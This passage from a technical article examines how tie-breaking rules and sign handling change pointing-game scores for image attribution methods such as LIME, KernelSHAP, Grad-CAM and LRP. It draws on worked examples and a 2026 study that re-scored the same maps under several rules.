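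The first-pixel score cannot exceed the any-pixel score either, because the first maximal pixel is one of the pixels that the any-pixel rule checks. The first-pixel score can be lower or higher than the random-pixel score of the same map. In the example, it was lower before the flip and higher afterwards. If the storage order were shuffled at random, the first-pixel score would on average equal the random-pixel score.

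A strict version of the rule could require every maximal pixel to lie on the object. Gu and colleagues imposed a similar condition on the strongest pixels in their modified version of the game. The strict score is 1 when k equals n and 0 otherwise, so it is never higher than the random-pixel score. Both the tied block and the constant map would score 0.

### Arguments for and against each rule

The any-pixel rule suits methods that choose regions. LIME ranks superpixels but not the pixels inside them, so all the pixels in a superpixel get the same value in the heatmap. If the top superpixel contains the object, it seems unfair to count a miss because one particular corner of the superpixel is background. The random-pixel rule can be unfair here too. If an object of 100 pixels lies entirely inside a superpixel of 627 pixels, LIME cannot choose a better superpixel, yet its random-pixel score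 is only 0.16.

The any-pixel rule gives full credit even when a region barely touches the object. A superpixel that is almost entirely grass scores a hit for "dog" if it includes one pixel of a paw. Larger superpixels are more likely to touch the object, and the user of LIME or KernelSHAP decides how many superpixels to make, so using fewer and larger ones can raise the score without improving the explanation. A single superpixel that covers the whole picture produces a constant map, which always scores a hit.

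The same incentive would apply to binary masks. A mask that keeps 20% of a 224 × 224 image has about 10,000 maximal pixels, and only one of them has to reach the object for the mask to score a hit.

The first-pixel rule is easy to program and always gives a plain hit or miss. Its result stays the same as long as the software and storage order do. It also avoids rewarding a map merely for having a large maximal set. But the pixel it selects is always on the upper edge of the tied region, which is a poor place to test. Suppose a 25 × 25-pixel superpixel contains a 23 × 23-pixel object, with a one-pixel margin on each side. The object fills 85% of the superpixel, but the first pixel is in the margin, so the map scores a miss. A 15-pixel tolerance would count this map as a hit, but not a map whose first pixel is more than 15 pixels from the object.

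The rule also treats left and right differently, which is arbitrary. If a region extends beyond the object on the left, its first pixel tends to be background, but if it extends equally far on the right, the first pixel may well be on the object. Mirroring an explanation makes it neither better nor worse, so a fair score should stay the same.

The random-pixel rule passes that test, and it is also the only one of the three whose average score stays the same when a little noise breaks the tie. Suppose a program adds a different random number, too small to see, to every pixel of the example map. The map now has a single highest pixel, which is equally likely to be any of the 20 in the block, so all three rules score a hit with a probability of 0.2. The expected score falls from 1 to 0.2 under the any-pixel rule and rises from 0 to 0.2 under the first-pixel rule, although the map looks the same.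 Rounding errors can have a similar effect on an any-pixel program that checks for exactly equal values.

A single map can now get a fraction instead of a hit or a miss, which makes the average harder to interpret. An overall score of 0.5 could mean that half the maps point at the object and half point elsewhere, or that the top region of every map lies half on the object.

Fractional scores also complicate the statistics. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two methods on the same pictures, counts the pictures where one method scores a hit and the other a miss. It cannot use a score of 0.2, so the evaluator needs another approach, such as repeatedly resampling the pictures and recalculating the difference between the two averages. Facebook's TorchRay would also need a change, because its tally accepts only 1 for a hit, −1 for a miss and 0 for a skipped case.

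Drawing one pixel at random from each map's maximal set would again score each map as a hit or a miss, but the total score would vary from run to run. For 500 maps that each have a 0.2 chance of a hit, the standard deviation of the score is 1.8 percentage points. Calculating the share of maximal pixels that count as hits avoids this variation.

### Turning binary masks into a peak

Some researchers have changed the map so that it has a peak to score. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, for example, summed and blurred its nearly binary masks. The four masks for each class covered 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of a VOC07 image, and 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% of a COCO image, because objects in COCO are smaller.

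Adding the masks can leave many pixels tied for the maximum. If each mask lies inside the next larger one, every pixel of the smallest mask gets the value 4, which means about 1,250 tied pixels on a 224 × 224 image with the VOC07 areas. The blur separates them by replacing each pixel's value with a weighted average of its surroundings, which favours pixels deep inside the region over those near its edge. The blur's standard deviation is about 20 pixels, which is also the radius of a disc covering 2.5% of the image.

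The table gives the resulting scores as percentages, with Grad-CAM for comparison. The scores for the extremal masks are averages over three runs. The score for all pictures comes before the slash, and the score for the difficult subset comes after it.

| Dataset and network | Extremal masks, summed and blurred | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VOC07, VGG16 | 88.0 / 76.1 | 86.6 / 74.0 |
| VOC07, ResNet50 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 90.4 / 82.3 |
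| COCO, VGG16 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 54.2 / 49.0 |
| COCO, ResNet50 | 56.5 / 51.5 | 57.3 / 52.3 |

The masks beat Grad-CAM only on VOC07 with VGG16. These are fair results for the whole procedure, but they depend on the four areas and the blur width as well as on the masks. The procedure also takes more computation, because each class in a picture needs four masks, or 6,400 optimisation steps at the paper's standard setting of 1,600 per mask.

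Blurring can also put the peak where no mask was. If a map has two small patches of equal size and value, a Gaussian blur merges them into one peak halfway between them when they are no more than two standard deviations apart, which is about 40 pixels here. The merged peak may still be on the object if the patches mark the two ends of a long one, but it may fall on the background if they mark two separate objects.

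In the 10 × 10 example, a slight blur that treats everything outside the image as zero moves the maximum to the centre of the block. Two pixels still tie, in rows 4 and 5 of column 3, because the block has an even number of rows. Both lie off the object, so the map scores 0 under all three rules, and the four pixels that overlap the object no longer earn any credit.

### Scoring squares instead of pixels

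White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) changed the pointing game instead, in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*. Their method, CLEAR Image, explains why a classifier labels an X-ray as diseased by comparing the X-ray with a synthetic healthy version. It divides the X-ray into segments, replaces some of them with their healthy counterparts and records how the classifier's output changes. A regression then gives each segment one importance score, which all its pixels share.

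The standard game did not suit these maps because they had no single maximum point and the pictures could contain several targets. White and colleagues therefore divided each image into 49 squares and gave each square the average value of its pixels. Their program checks the squares from highest to lowest average, counting a hit if a square contains part of a target and a miss if it doesn't, and stops when every target has at least one hit. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of squares checked. If an image has two targets, and the first square hits one, the next two miss, and the fourth hits the other, the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

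The researchers tested the method on 100 artificial images and on 95 chest X-rays in which a hospital doctor had marked pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In this game, CLEAR Image beat competing methods including LIME and Grad-CAM by an average of 31% on the artificial images and 27% on the X-rays. The comparison also included extremal masks, summed and blurred as for VOC07. The researchers designed the game with their own kind of map in mind, so it would also be useful to know how the methods compare under the ordinary tie rules.

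In 17% of the X-rays, two or more segments were each enough on their own to make the classifier more than 99% confident of disease. White and colleagues call this "causal overdetermination". A map of such an X-ray can correctly mark several places, but a single point can show only one of them, so there is good reason to look beyond the first peak.

Averaging over squares reduces ties but does not rule them out. The 10 × 10 example divides into 25 squares of 2 × 2 pixels. Four squares lie entirely inside the tied block, have an average of 1, and contain none of the object. The next two squares have an average of 0.5, and both contain part of the object. The program therefore counts four misses and then a hit, for a score of 1/5 = 0.2. The tie between the first four squares does not affect the score because all four are misses.

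For the constant map, all 25 squares tie, and the published procedure does not specify their order. If the program checks them row by row, it counts seven misses before its first hit, and the score is 1/8. Nine of the squares contain part of the object, so other orders could give scores from 1, if one of those nine comes first, to 1/17, if all nine come last.

The averages can also change which region ranks first. The X-rays are 256 × 256 pixels, so each of the 49 squares covers about 1,340 pixels. If a 250-pixel segment has an importance of 1 and the rest of its square is empty, the square's average is 0.19. A segment with an importance of 0.3 that fills its whole square gives an average of 0.3 and ranks higher. The game then penalises the method for marking a small region precisely, even though the method had ranked that region first.

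Other software uses the pointing game's name for metrics that don't locate a maximal pixel. InterpretDL's PointGame class, which cites the 2016 paper, keeps every pixel above 25% of the highest value by default. It then reports precision, the share of the kept pixels that lie on the object, and recall, the share of the object that they cover. Microsoft's *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.evaluation.pointing_game* defines a "high energy pointing game" that also keeps all pixels above a threshold.

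Quantus would give the map with the tied block a perfect score, but InterpretDL gives it a precision of 4/20 = 0.2. This equals the random-pixel score because the pixels above the threshold are exactly the maximal set. Its recall is 4/25 = 0.16. InterpretDL also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random object pixel has a higher value than a random background pixel, with ties counting as half. An uninformative map scores 0.5. The tied block scores slightly worse, 0.473, because it covers 16% of the object but 21% of the background.

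## A 2026 study that scored the same maps under three rules

On real maps, the effect of a tie rule depends on how often the top region straddles the edge of an object. *Playing the network backward* scored one set of maps for 565 photographs under the any-pixel rule, under the random-pixel rule, and after averaging each map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels. KernelSHAP and LIME took the first two places on all three networks under the any-pixel rule, but neither came first on any network under either of the other two rules.

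### Pictures, networks and contestants

Jakob Paul Zimmermann and four co-authors wrote the paper to present their two attribution methods, the Stopping Game (SG) and the Routing Game (RG), which treat the backward pass through a network as a two-player game. They compare the scoring rules in an appendix. They have a stake in the result, because two rival methods score well ahead of theirs under the any-pixel rule.

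The photographs come from ImageNet-S, which adds pixel-accurate object masks to part of ImageNet. The study drew 50 classes, set aside one photograph per class for tuning, and tested on the rest. It excluded one test photograph because the object lay entirely outside the central 224 × 224 pixels that the networks receive. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

The study scored the maps with Quantus, using absolute values and no tolerance around the object. The overall score is the mean over 565 pictures, so each picture counts for 0.18 percentage points, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over classes. The study presents the any-pixel rule as the protocol of the 2016 excitation backpropagation paper, but that paper has no rule for ties, and the any-pixel rule comes from Quantus.

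The methods did not all get the same amount of tuning. On ViT-B/16, the authors tried 672 settings of RG and 15 of LRP-γ, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives extra influence to positive weights. For each method, they kept the setting that did best on three localisation metrics, including the pointing game. LIME and KernelSHAP each ran with a single fixed setting of 80 superpixels. The gaps between methods therefore partly reflect tuning, but tuning does not explain why one method's score changes from rule to rule, since the maps stay the same.

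### The effect of the tie rule on ViT-B/16

The table shows 12 of the 16 rows for the transformer. The maximal set column gives the median number of pixels that share a map's highest value. The random-pixel score is the exact expected value.

| Method | Any-pixel score | Random-pixel score | Score after averaging over cells | Maximal set (median pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 | 1,031 |
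| LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 | 1,104 |
| TIBAV | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 | 256 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 | 1 |
| RG+Eq | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.919 | 1 |
| LRP-ε | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.904 | 1 |
| RG | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.888 | 1 |
| GAE | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.743 | 256 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 | 1 |
| Attention rollout | 0.565 | 0.516 | 0.565 | 256 |
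| Input gradient | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 | 1 |

Like attention rollout, TIBAV and GAE build maps from a transformer's attention weights. AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers, and LRP-ε adds a small term to stabilise LRP's divisions. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of the picture, and RG+Eq averages the RG maps of 50 transformed copies.

KernelSHAP leads LRP-γ by 8.8 points under the any-pixel rule but trails it by 4.0 under the random-pixel rule. Among all 16 rows, this change of rule moves KernelSHAP from first to fifth, LIME from second to twelfth, and TIBAV from third to eighth. LIME falls below SmoothGrad, which it beat by 19 points under the any-pixel rule. Of the 120 pairs of rows, 22 change order, and each of those 22 includes a method whose maps usually have ties.

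Dividing the random-pixel score by the any-pixel score gives the average share of the maximal set that lies inside the object mask, counting only maps whose maximal set touches the object. This share is 87% for KernelSHAP (0.833/0.961) and 77% for LIME. Most of their hits were therefore more than a slight overlap, and KernelSHAP's top superpixel usually lay mainly on the object. Both methods could find the object, but the any-pixel rule overstated how well they did so, more for LIME than for KernelSHAP.

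The maximal sets are larger than the 627 pixels that each of 80 equal superpixels would have. SLIC treats the requested number of superpixels as approximate and may return fewer, larger ones. Large superpixels may also rank first more often, because removing one hides more of the picture. If so, the any-pixel rule favours these methods twice, since the top-ranked region is also one of the most likely to touch the object.

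Another metric in the study, top-k intersection, supports the lower scores. It is the share of a map's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object. In more than half of the LIME and KernelSHAP maps, the maximal set has over 1,000 pixels, so all 1,000 come from it, and which ones are chosen depends on how the sorting program orders equal values. The metric then comes close to the random-pixel score. On ViT-B/16, it is 0.823 for KernelSHAP and 0.686 for LIME, each within about a point of that score and far below the any-pixel score.

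The usual 15-pixel tolerance would have narrowed the gap between the rules, especially for the attention maps. If the object covers only one corner pixel of a 16 × 16 patch, the tolerance raises the random-pixel score from 1/256 to 0.74. Programs that use this tolerance should therefore produce smaller differences between the rules than this study found.

### The leaders on all three networks

| Network | Any-pixel rule | Random-pixel rule | After averaging over cells |
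|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | KernelSHAP 0.961, LIME 0.897 | LRP-γ 0.873, AttnLRP and RG+Eq 0.855 | LRP-γ 0.968, AttnLRP 0.926 |
| VGG-16 | LIME 0.972, KernelSHAP 0.954 | LRP-ε 0.832, LIME and KernelSHAP 0.826 | Grad-CAM++ 0.924, Grad-CAM 0.920 |
| ResNet-50 | KernelSHAP 0.965, LIME 0.926 | Grad-CAM 0.862, LayerCAM 0.860 | Grad-CAM 0.959, LayerCAM and LRP-γ 0.958 |

Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently.

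The result on ResNet-50 resembles that on the transformer. Under the random-pixel rule, KernelSHAP drops from first to fifth of 13 and LIME from second to tenth. On VGG-16, LIME leads the best method without superpixels by 14 points under the any-pixel rule. Under the random-pixel rule, the top six rows are within 1.7 points of one another, or about ten photographs, so the table does not establish that LRP-ε is the best method for VGG-16.

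The authors' own methods rise in the rankings when the superpixel methods fall, but they do not come first on any network under any of the three rules. On ViT-B/16, RG+Eq rises from joint fifth to joint second under the random-pixel rule. It trails TIBAV by 2.3 points under the any-pixel rule but leads it by 7.1 under the random-pixel rule. On ResNet-50, the better of the two RG rows moves only from ninth to eighth. These results give little reason to suspect that the authors chose a rule to favor their own methods, and their main tables keep the any-pixel scores.

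Grad-CAM's score drops by up to about one percentage point under the random-pixel rule, for example from 0.830 to 0.823 on VGG-16. The median size of its maximal set is one pixel, but a few of its maps must have ties for the score to drop. These maps may be blank, or they may peak at the edge of the image, where interpolation has no further grid value to blend with and can leave a short run of equal pixels. The median doesn't show such cases, so an extra column counting the tied maps would have been useful.

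### Why averaging helps some maps and not others

The scores in the last column come from maps divided into 196 cells of 16 × 16 pixels, with every value in a cell replaced by the cell's average. Averaging greatly raises the scores of most maps with a single maximal pixel. The largest gain in the study is 21.6 points, for LRP-γ on VGG-16. Its any-pixel score of 0.692 is the lowest of the 15 rows for that network, below even the plain input gradient, but its score after averaging, 0.908, ties for fifth.

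Part of the gain comes from removing stray bright pixels. Suppose one background pixel has a value of 10 and the rest of its cell is zero, while every pixel in a cell on the object has a value of 4. The original map peaks on the background and scores a miss. Averaging gives the background cell 10/256 ≈ 0.04 and the object cell 4, so the averaged map scores a hit. The blur that Zhang and colleagues applied to gradient maps in 2016 works in much the same way.

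The rest comes from a larger target. The appendix does not specify how a cell is compared with the object mask, but a cell appears to count as a hit if any of its pixels is on the object. A 224 × 224 picture has 14 × 14 of these cells, which coincide with the patches of ViT-B/16. TIBAV, GAE and attention rollout give each patch one value, which the program copies to all 256 pixels, so averaging over the patch does not change their attention maps. Their scores after averaging equal their any-pixel scores to three decimal places. If a cell had to lie at least half on the object, or if only its central pixels counted, some patches at the edges of objects would almost certainly have become misses.

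So the any-pixel rule is still lenient, but every method now benefits from that leniency. An object of 48 × 48 pixels covers 2,304 pixels but can touch as many as 16 cells, which cover 4,096 pixels. A peak up to 15 pixels to the side of the object can count as a hit if its cell contains part of the object.

The Grad-CAM results on VGG-16 give an idea of how much counting a whole cell instead of one pixel raises the score. Grad-CAM's maps are interpolated from a 14 × 14 grid, the same grid as the cells, so they are smooth and have few stray bright pixels. Averaging should seldom move their peak far, yet their score rises by 9 points, from 0.830 to 0.920. Most of that gain therefore probably comes from the larger target. If the larger target adds about as much to the score of LRP-γ on the same network, it accounts for a little under half of the 21.6-point gain. The study did not separate the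 effect of averaging from that of the larger target, which it could have done by also scoring the central pixel of each winning cell.

A larger target may produce only a small gain. The input gradient's score on ViT-B/16 rises by just 2.1 points, from 0.361 to 0.382, with the same cells as the other methods.

KernelSHAP and LIME score lower after averaging than under the any-pixel rule, but higher than under the random-pixel rule. A cell on the border of the top superpixel contains pixels from neighbouring superpixels, whose lower values reduce its average. The cells with the highest averages therefore tend to lie well inside the superpixel. For example, if the top superpixel fills rows and columns 5 to 44 and a tall object begins in column 35, the any-pixel rule gives a hit and the random-pixel score is 0.25. Only one cell, in rows and columns 17 to 32, lies entirely inside the superpixel.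 It has the highest average but does not reach the object, so the averaged map scores a miss. A larger superpixel can contain several complete cells with equal averages. These cells tie, and the any-pixel rule again helps.

The size of a map's units does not determine its score. TIBAV, GAE and attention rollout all have maximal sets of 256 pixels, yet their any-pixel scores range from 0.565 to 0.878. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) makes a similar argument about other localisation metrics. It acknowledges that the smooth, coarse maps of Grad-CAM may have an advantage when a metric adds up values inside the object. But it points out that Grad-CAM's results varied considerably between pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch, while those of Feature Permutation, which scores patches of 16 × 16 pixels, stayed relatively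 stable.

It is uncertain how far the figures in *Playing the network backward* carry over to other settings. All the re-scored maps come from one 50-class subset of ImageNet. The authors also ran the pointing game on 2,743 samples from PASCAL VOC 2012, where pictures often contain several kinds of object, but did not re-score those maps. The re-scoring used only one setting, 80 superpixels, so it cannot show how fast the any-pixel advantage grows as superpixels get larger. The results also do not include the first-pixel rule.

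### Ties in other recent evaluations

Few recent evaluations of attribution maps correct for ties in this way. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used Quantus to compare 13 attribution methods on eight networks and 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-S. They describe a hit as a "single maximum-attribution pixel" inside the object's bounding box, but when several pixels tie for the maximum, Quantus accepts any of them. LIME, one of the 13 methods, scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On ViT-B/16 it scored 0.87, second only to Grad-CAM's 0.93.

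Ties make those LIME scores hard to interpret. Nishankar and colleagues calculate that a random pixel would land in the box 59% of the time, because the boxes cover 59% of the picture on average. A random superpixel has a better chance. A centred square box with that area is 172 pixels wide and leaves a margin of 26 pixels on each side. A square superpixel 32 pixels wide, about the size of the maximal sets in *Playing the network backward*, is too wide for that margin, so it touches the box and scores a hit wherever it lies in the picture. The benchmark also includes a stricter test, the share of a map's total value inside the exact outline, but applies it only to gradient and CAM methods, so it can't be used to check the LIME scores.

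Other researchers score hits without relying on a single maximal pixel. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) produces masks that commonly have no single maximal point, and counts a hit when more than half of the mask lies inside the object's outline. For a mask of ones and zeros, that share equals the random-pixel score, so a score above 0.5 becomes a hit and any other score a miss. The tied block from the 10 × 10 example, with a share of 0.2, would be a miss. *LEMON* (2026), a method that explains models with several types of input, defines hits using the top few superpixels with positive weights. Both approaches suit maps made of regions, but their scores are not comparable with ordinary pointing-game scores.

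Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, has examined ties more directly. In *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 lists of beauty products from Amazon data, each with one correct product and 30 randomly sampled alternatives. The evaluation program stored the correct product first and used a stable sort, which leaves tied items in their original order, so the correct product won every tie. One simple scoring method achieved 0.85 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the correct item near the top. When ties were broken by a fixed scramble of user and product numbers, the same product scores gave an NDCG of 0.17.

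The drop is much larger than any in the pointing-game study, because nearly every list had the correct product in a tie and the storage order always favoured it. If all 31 products tie, the stable sort always puts the correct one in the top ten, while random tie-breaking does so with probability 10/31, or 0.32. Guo and colleagues calculated the exact expected NDCG for the Amazon lists, 0.1693, and checked it against 100 different scrambles, which averaged 0.1694. The random-pixel score is the same kind of exact average.

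Guo and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their tie rule, report how common ties are, and give the result under another rule or as an exact average. The appendix to *Playing the network backward* gives the rule, the median size of the maximal set and the exact average. Guo and colleagues also recommend reordering the candidates to check that the score stays the same. An equivalent check for the pointing game is to flip each finished map together with its mask, as in the 10 × 10 example.

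Agreement between two programs can't replace such a check, because both may break ties the same way. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) describes a test that selected the top 20% of 3,376 frames from a driving dataset. Only 326 frames scored above the cut-off and 366 tied at it, so the tie rule decided 52% of the selection. When ties went to the earliest frames, two independent systems picked the same ones and seemed to agree. Two separately written versions of the metric also matched to three decimal places as long as both used a stable sort. Two pointing-game programs that both call NumPy's argmax would match on tied maps for the same reason.

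## What taking absolute values does to the peak

Two evaluators can apply the same tie rule to the same explanations and still get different scores if one keeps minus signs and the other takes absolute values. An evaluator can take absolute values at two stages. Many methods first give each pixel three values, for red, green and blue, and the evaluator can take their absolute values before combining them into one number. The evaluator can also take absolute values in the finished map, which has one number per pixel. Either step can move the peak, but the arguments for them differ.

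### Combining the colour channels

Suppose a gradient method gives three pixels the channel values in the first column below. The other columns show four ways to turn each pixel's values into one number, with the highest result in bold.

| Red, green, blue | Sum | Absolute value of the sum | Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3, 0) | 0 | 0 | **3** | **6** |
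| (1, 1, 1) | **3** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (−2, −1, −1) | −4 | **4** | 2 | 4 |

Each pixel is the peak in at least one column. The values 3 and −3 cancel in the sum, and taking the absolute value afterwards does not recover their magnitudes.

For a gradient, the sum is the rate at which the class score changes when all three channels get brighter by the same amount. At the first pixel, raising every channel by 0.01 changes the score by 0.03 − 0.03 = 0. Raising red by 0.01 and lowering green by 0.01 increases the score by 0.06. The classifier is sensitive to this pixel's colour but not to its brightness, and the signed sum measures only sensitivity to brightness.

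Zhang and colleagues used the largest absolute value over the channels at each pixel. They report that taking the mean instead gave worse results, but they give no figures. They probably mean the mean of the absolute values, in which case they compared two ways of combining magnitudes and did not test whether to keep signs. The two rules can rank pixels differently. A pixel with channel values (3, 0, 0) scores higher than one with (2, 2, 2) under the maximum, 3 to 2, but lower under the mean, 1 to 2.

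LRP needs different treatment because its channel values are shares of the output score, so a pixel's total contribution is the sum of its channels with their signs. An LRP pixel with the values (3, −3, 0) contributes 0 in total, since its red value supports the class as much as its green value counts against it. Taking the largest absolute value would rank this pixel above one with the values (1, 1, 1), whose total contribution is 3.

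### Removing signs from the finished map

Once each pixel has a single value, the effect of taking absolute values depends on just two numbers, the map's highest value and its lowest:

- If the highest value is further from zero than a negative lowest value, or if the map has no negative values, the maximal set stays the same.
- If a negative lowest value is further from zero, the pixels with that value become the maximal set.
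- If the two are equally far from zero on opposite sides, the pixels with either value tie.

The peak therefore either stays where it was or moves to the lowest point of the map. The next table shows this for two-pixel maps, with one pixel on the object and one on the background. The last column shows a third treatment, which replaces negative values with zero.

| Object pixel | Background pixel | Signed values | Absolute values | Negative values set to zero |
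|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.9 | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| −0.9 | 0.8 | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Hit | Tie | Hit |
| −0.2 | −0.7 | Hit | Miss | Tie |

Taking absolute values turns the first map from a hit into a miss and the second from a miss into a hit, so it can lower or raise a method's score. The fourth map has no positive values, and so no evidence for the class, but with signed values it still scores a hit because the object pixel is the less negative of the two.

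Setting negative values to zero leaves the signed peak in place as long as the map has a positive value somewhere. Taking absolute values afterwards changes nothing, because no negative values remain. Taking absolute values therefore doesn't affect Grad-CAM maps, gradient maps built from magnitudes, or maps that combine only attention weights. It can change the results for LRP, CAM, LIME and KernelSHAP, and so can change how those methods compare with the others.

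### What a minus sign means

The best argument for using magnitudes comes from gradients. A derivative of −5 at a pixel on a black dog means that the score for "dog" would rise if that pixel became slightly darker. On a white dog, the derivative might be +5, which means the score would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. The classifier is equally sensitive to the dog's coat in both cases, but if the signs are kept, the peak could fall on a weakly positive background pixel instead of the black dog.

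In LRP and KernelSHAP, a negative value means evidence against the class. Suppose a picture shows an elephant and a zebra, and KernelSHAP's map for "elephant" gives a superpixel on the elephant a value of 0.8 and one on the zebra −0.9. The negative value means that adding the zebra's superpixel to the picture lowers the "elephant" score on average. If we take absolute values, the map peaks on the zebra and scores a miss, even though KernelSHAP correctly marked the zebra as evidence against "elephant". Methods that never report negative evidence can't lose a hit this way.

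Signed values suit the pointing game better whenever the sign separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. Absolute values may still be preferable for KernelSHAP when the goal is to find the region that influenced the classifier most, in either direction. But the object mask is then a poor standard, because strong evidence against "elephant" will often lie outside the elephant.

The effect of taking absolute values depends on other processing steps, such as blurring. If neighbouring pixels have values of 5 and −5, a blur that weights them equally gives 0, but taking absolute values before the blur gives 5. Zhang and colleagues blurred their LRP maps, and they mention absolute values only for gradients and deconvolution. Their rule of taking the "maximum point" suggests that they kept LRP's signs, in which case nearby positive and negative values partly cancelled in the blur.

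Two programs that both take absolute values can still find different peaks if they rescale the map differently first. Min-max scaling, a common method, sets the lowest value of a map to 0 and the highest to 1. It turns 0.8 and −0.9 into 1 and 0, so taking absolute values afterwards has no effect. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead gives 0.89 and −1, and taking absolute values then moves the peak to the second pixel.

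### Why the contrastive gradient map vanished

The contrastive method from 2016, which subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", depends on the sign of each value. Suppose the subtraction leaves 0.2 on the elephant, −0.3 on the zebra and 0.1 on the grass. The peak is on the elephant, but taking absolute values would move it to the zebra, which the subtraction was meant to suppress. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by setting negative values to zero.

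Among the other methods, the subtraction helped deconvolution but not CAM or gradients. This is because of how each method's map for the class differs from its map for the dual unit, which has the opposite weights. The scores below are for GoogLeNet on the difficult subset of VOC07.

| Method | Map for the dual unit | Original score | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The same map | 61.4% | Map is zero everywhere |
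| CAM | The same map with opposite signs | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Deconvolution | A different map | 49.4% | 67.7% |

Negating the output unit's weights negates every derivative, so a pixel with the gradient (3, −3, 0) has (−3, 3, 0) for the dual unit. The largest absolute value is 3 in both cases, so the difference is 0, as it is at every pixel. If the program subtracted the signed gradients first, the result would be (6, −6, 0), whose largest absolute value is 6. Every value in the original map would double, and the peak would stay where it was. The subtraction therefore could not have improved the gradient's score in either order.

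CAM shows this doubling because its maps keep their signs. A grid cell with a value of 4 has −4 in the dual map, so subtracting the dual map gives 4 − (−4) = 8. With absolute values, the result would have been 4 − 4 = 0, and the CAM map would have vanished as well.

Deconvolution behaves differently because it discards negative signals at every ReLU layer as it propagates backward. If the signals arriving at two units are 2 and −1, the original pass turns them into 2 and 0. In the dual pass, the signals are −2 and 1, which become 0 and 1. The two passes continue through different units and generally produce different maps.

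Zhang and colleagues divided each deconvolution map by the sum of its absolute values before subtracting, so that both maps had the same total. Suppose the scaled map for "elephant" has 0.4 on the elephant and 0.6 on the zebra, and the dual map has 0.1 and 0.9. The original map peaks on the zebra, but subtracting the dual map leaves 0.3 on the elephant and −0.3 on the zebra, so the peak moves to the elephant. Corrections of this kind, which require two backward passes instead of one, can explain the gain of 18.3 points.

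The vanished gradient map is constant, so all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture tie for the highest value. A scoring program may not warn about the tie. If the two maps come from separate calculations with slightly different rounding errors, subtracting them may even leave a single highest pixel, whose position carries no information about the object.

A gradient map can become constant without any subtraction. In another test on GoogLeNet, Zhang and colleagues computed gradient and deconvolution maps at three intermediate layers, taking the largest gradient magnitude across each layer's feature maps. Neither method gave a meaningful map at the last of these layers, where the grid was only 7 cells across on the shorter side. They explain that these maps do not depend on how strongly that layer's units respond to the picture.

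After this layer, GoogLeNet averages each feature map over the whole grid and multiplies the average by a weight wₖ for the class. With a 7 × 7 grid, the derivative of the class score with respect to feature map k is wₖ/49 in every cell. The largest absolute value across the feature maps is therefore the same in every cell, so all 49 cells tie for the maximum. Summing the signed values instead would also produce a tie. CAM multiplies the weights by the feature maps' values, which differ from cell to cell, so it can still locate an object at this layer.

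The 2026 study of tie rules chose each method's settings on 50 validation pictures and rejected any setting that gave a blank map for even one of them. This ruled out 5 of the 40 settings of its Stopping Game on VGG-16. Without this check, the any-pixel rule could have favoured those settings.

### Sign settings in software

Descriptions of the pointing game differ on whether an attribution's sign matters. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), who propose an alternative called the Weighting Game, say the pointing game tests the pixel with the highest magnitude. The Quantus package description refers to the attribution with the "highest score", which suggests signed values. If the value with the highest magnitude in a map is negative, the two descriptions give different peaks.

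Quantus lets the user choose whether to take absolute values, through a setting called *abs*. In an example notebook, Quantus runs the pointing game on gradient maps with the default settings and prints 20 results, 12 of them hits. It also prints a warning that the score is likely to be sensitive to absolute values, which "may destroy or skew information in the explanation". The output does not show whether the program took absolute values. Users can check with *metric.get_params*, the command Quantus' *Getting Started* recommends for inspecting a metric's settings.

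Defaults vary within the Quantus library. Its metric for the area under the ROC curve keeps signs by default. So does Focus, which uses mosaics of four pictures, two of them from the target class. Quantus defines the Focus score as the share of the map's positive values that falls on those two pictures, so taking absolute values would count evidence against the class as evidence for it.

The explanation function combines the colour channels before the metric is applied, so changing *abs* in the metric does not undo that step. The example code in *Getting Started* sums the absolute gradients across channels, so (3, −3, 0) becomes 6. For integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, the same code sums the signed values. The Quantus ImageNet tutorial has its own gradient function, which sums signed values by default, so (3, −3, 0)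 becomes 0 and stays 0 even if the metric then takes absolute values. An evaluator who reports only that the metric used absolute values therefore omits how the channels were combined, which can move the peak.

Quantus' *User guidelines* list signed or unsigned attributions among the settings that usually affect results significantly, and caution that the library's metrics may differ from the original authors' versions. MindSpore XAI's scoring function does not take absolute values, so negative values in the map stay negative unless the user converts them first. Users of the *pointing game* module in Facebook Research's TorchRay decide whether to take absolute values when they pick the point to score.

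The 2026 study took absolute values of every finished map, so its comparison of tie rules does not measure how signs affect the scores. With signed values, its LRP, LIME and KernelSHAP scores might be higher or lower, while its Grad-CAM scores would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues did not score the same finished maps with and without absolute values either.

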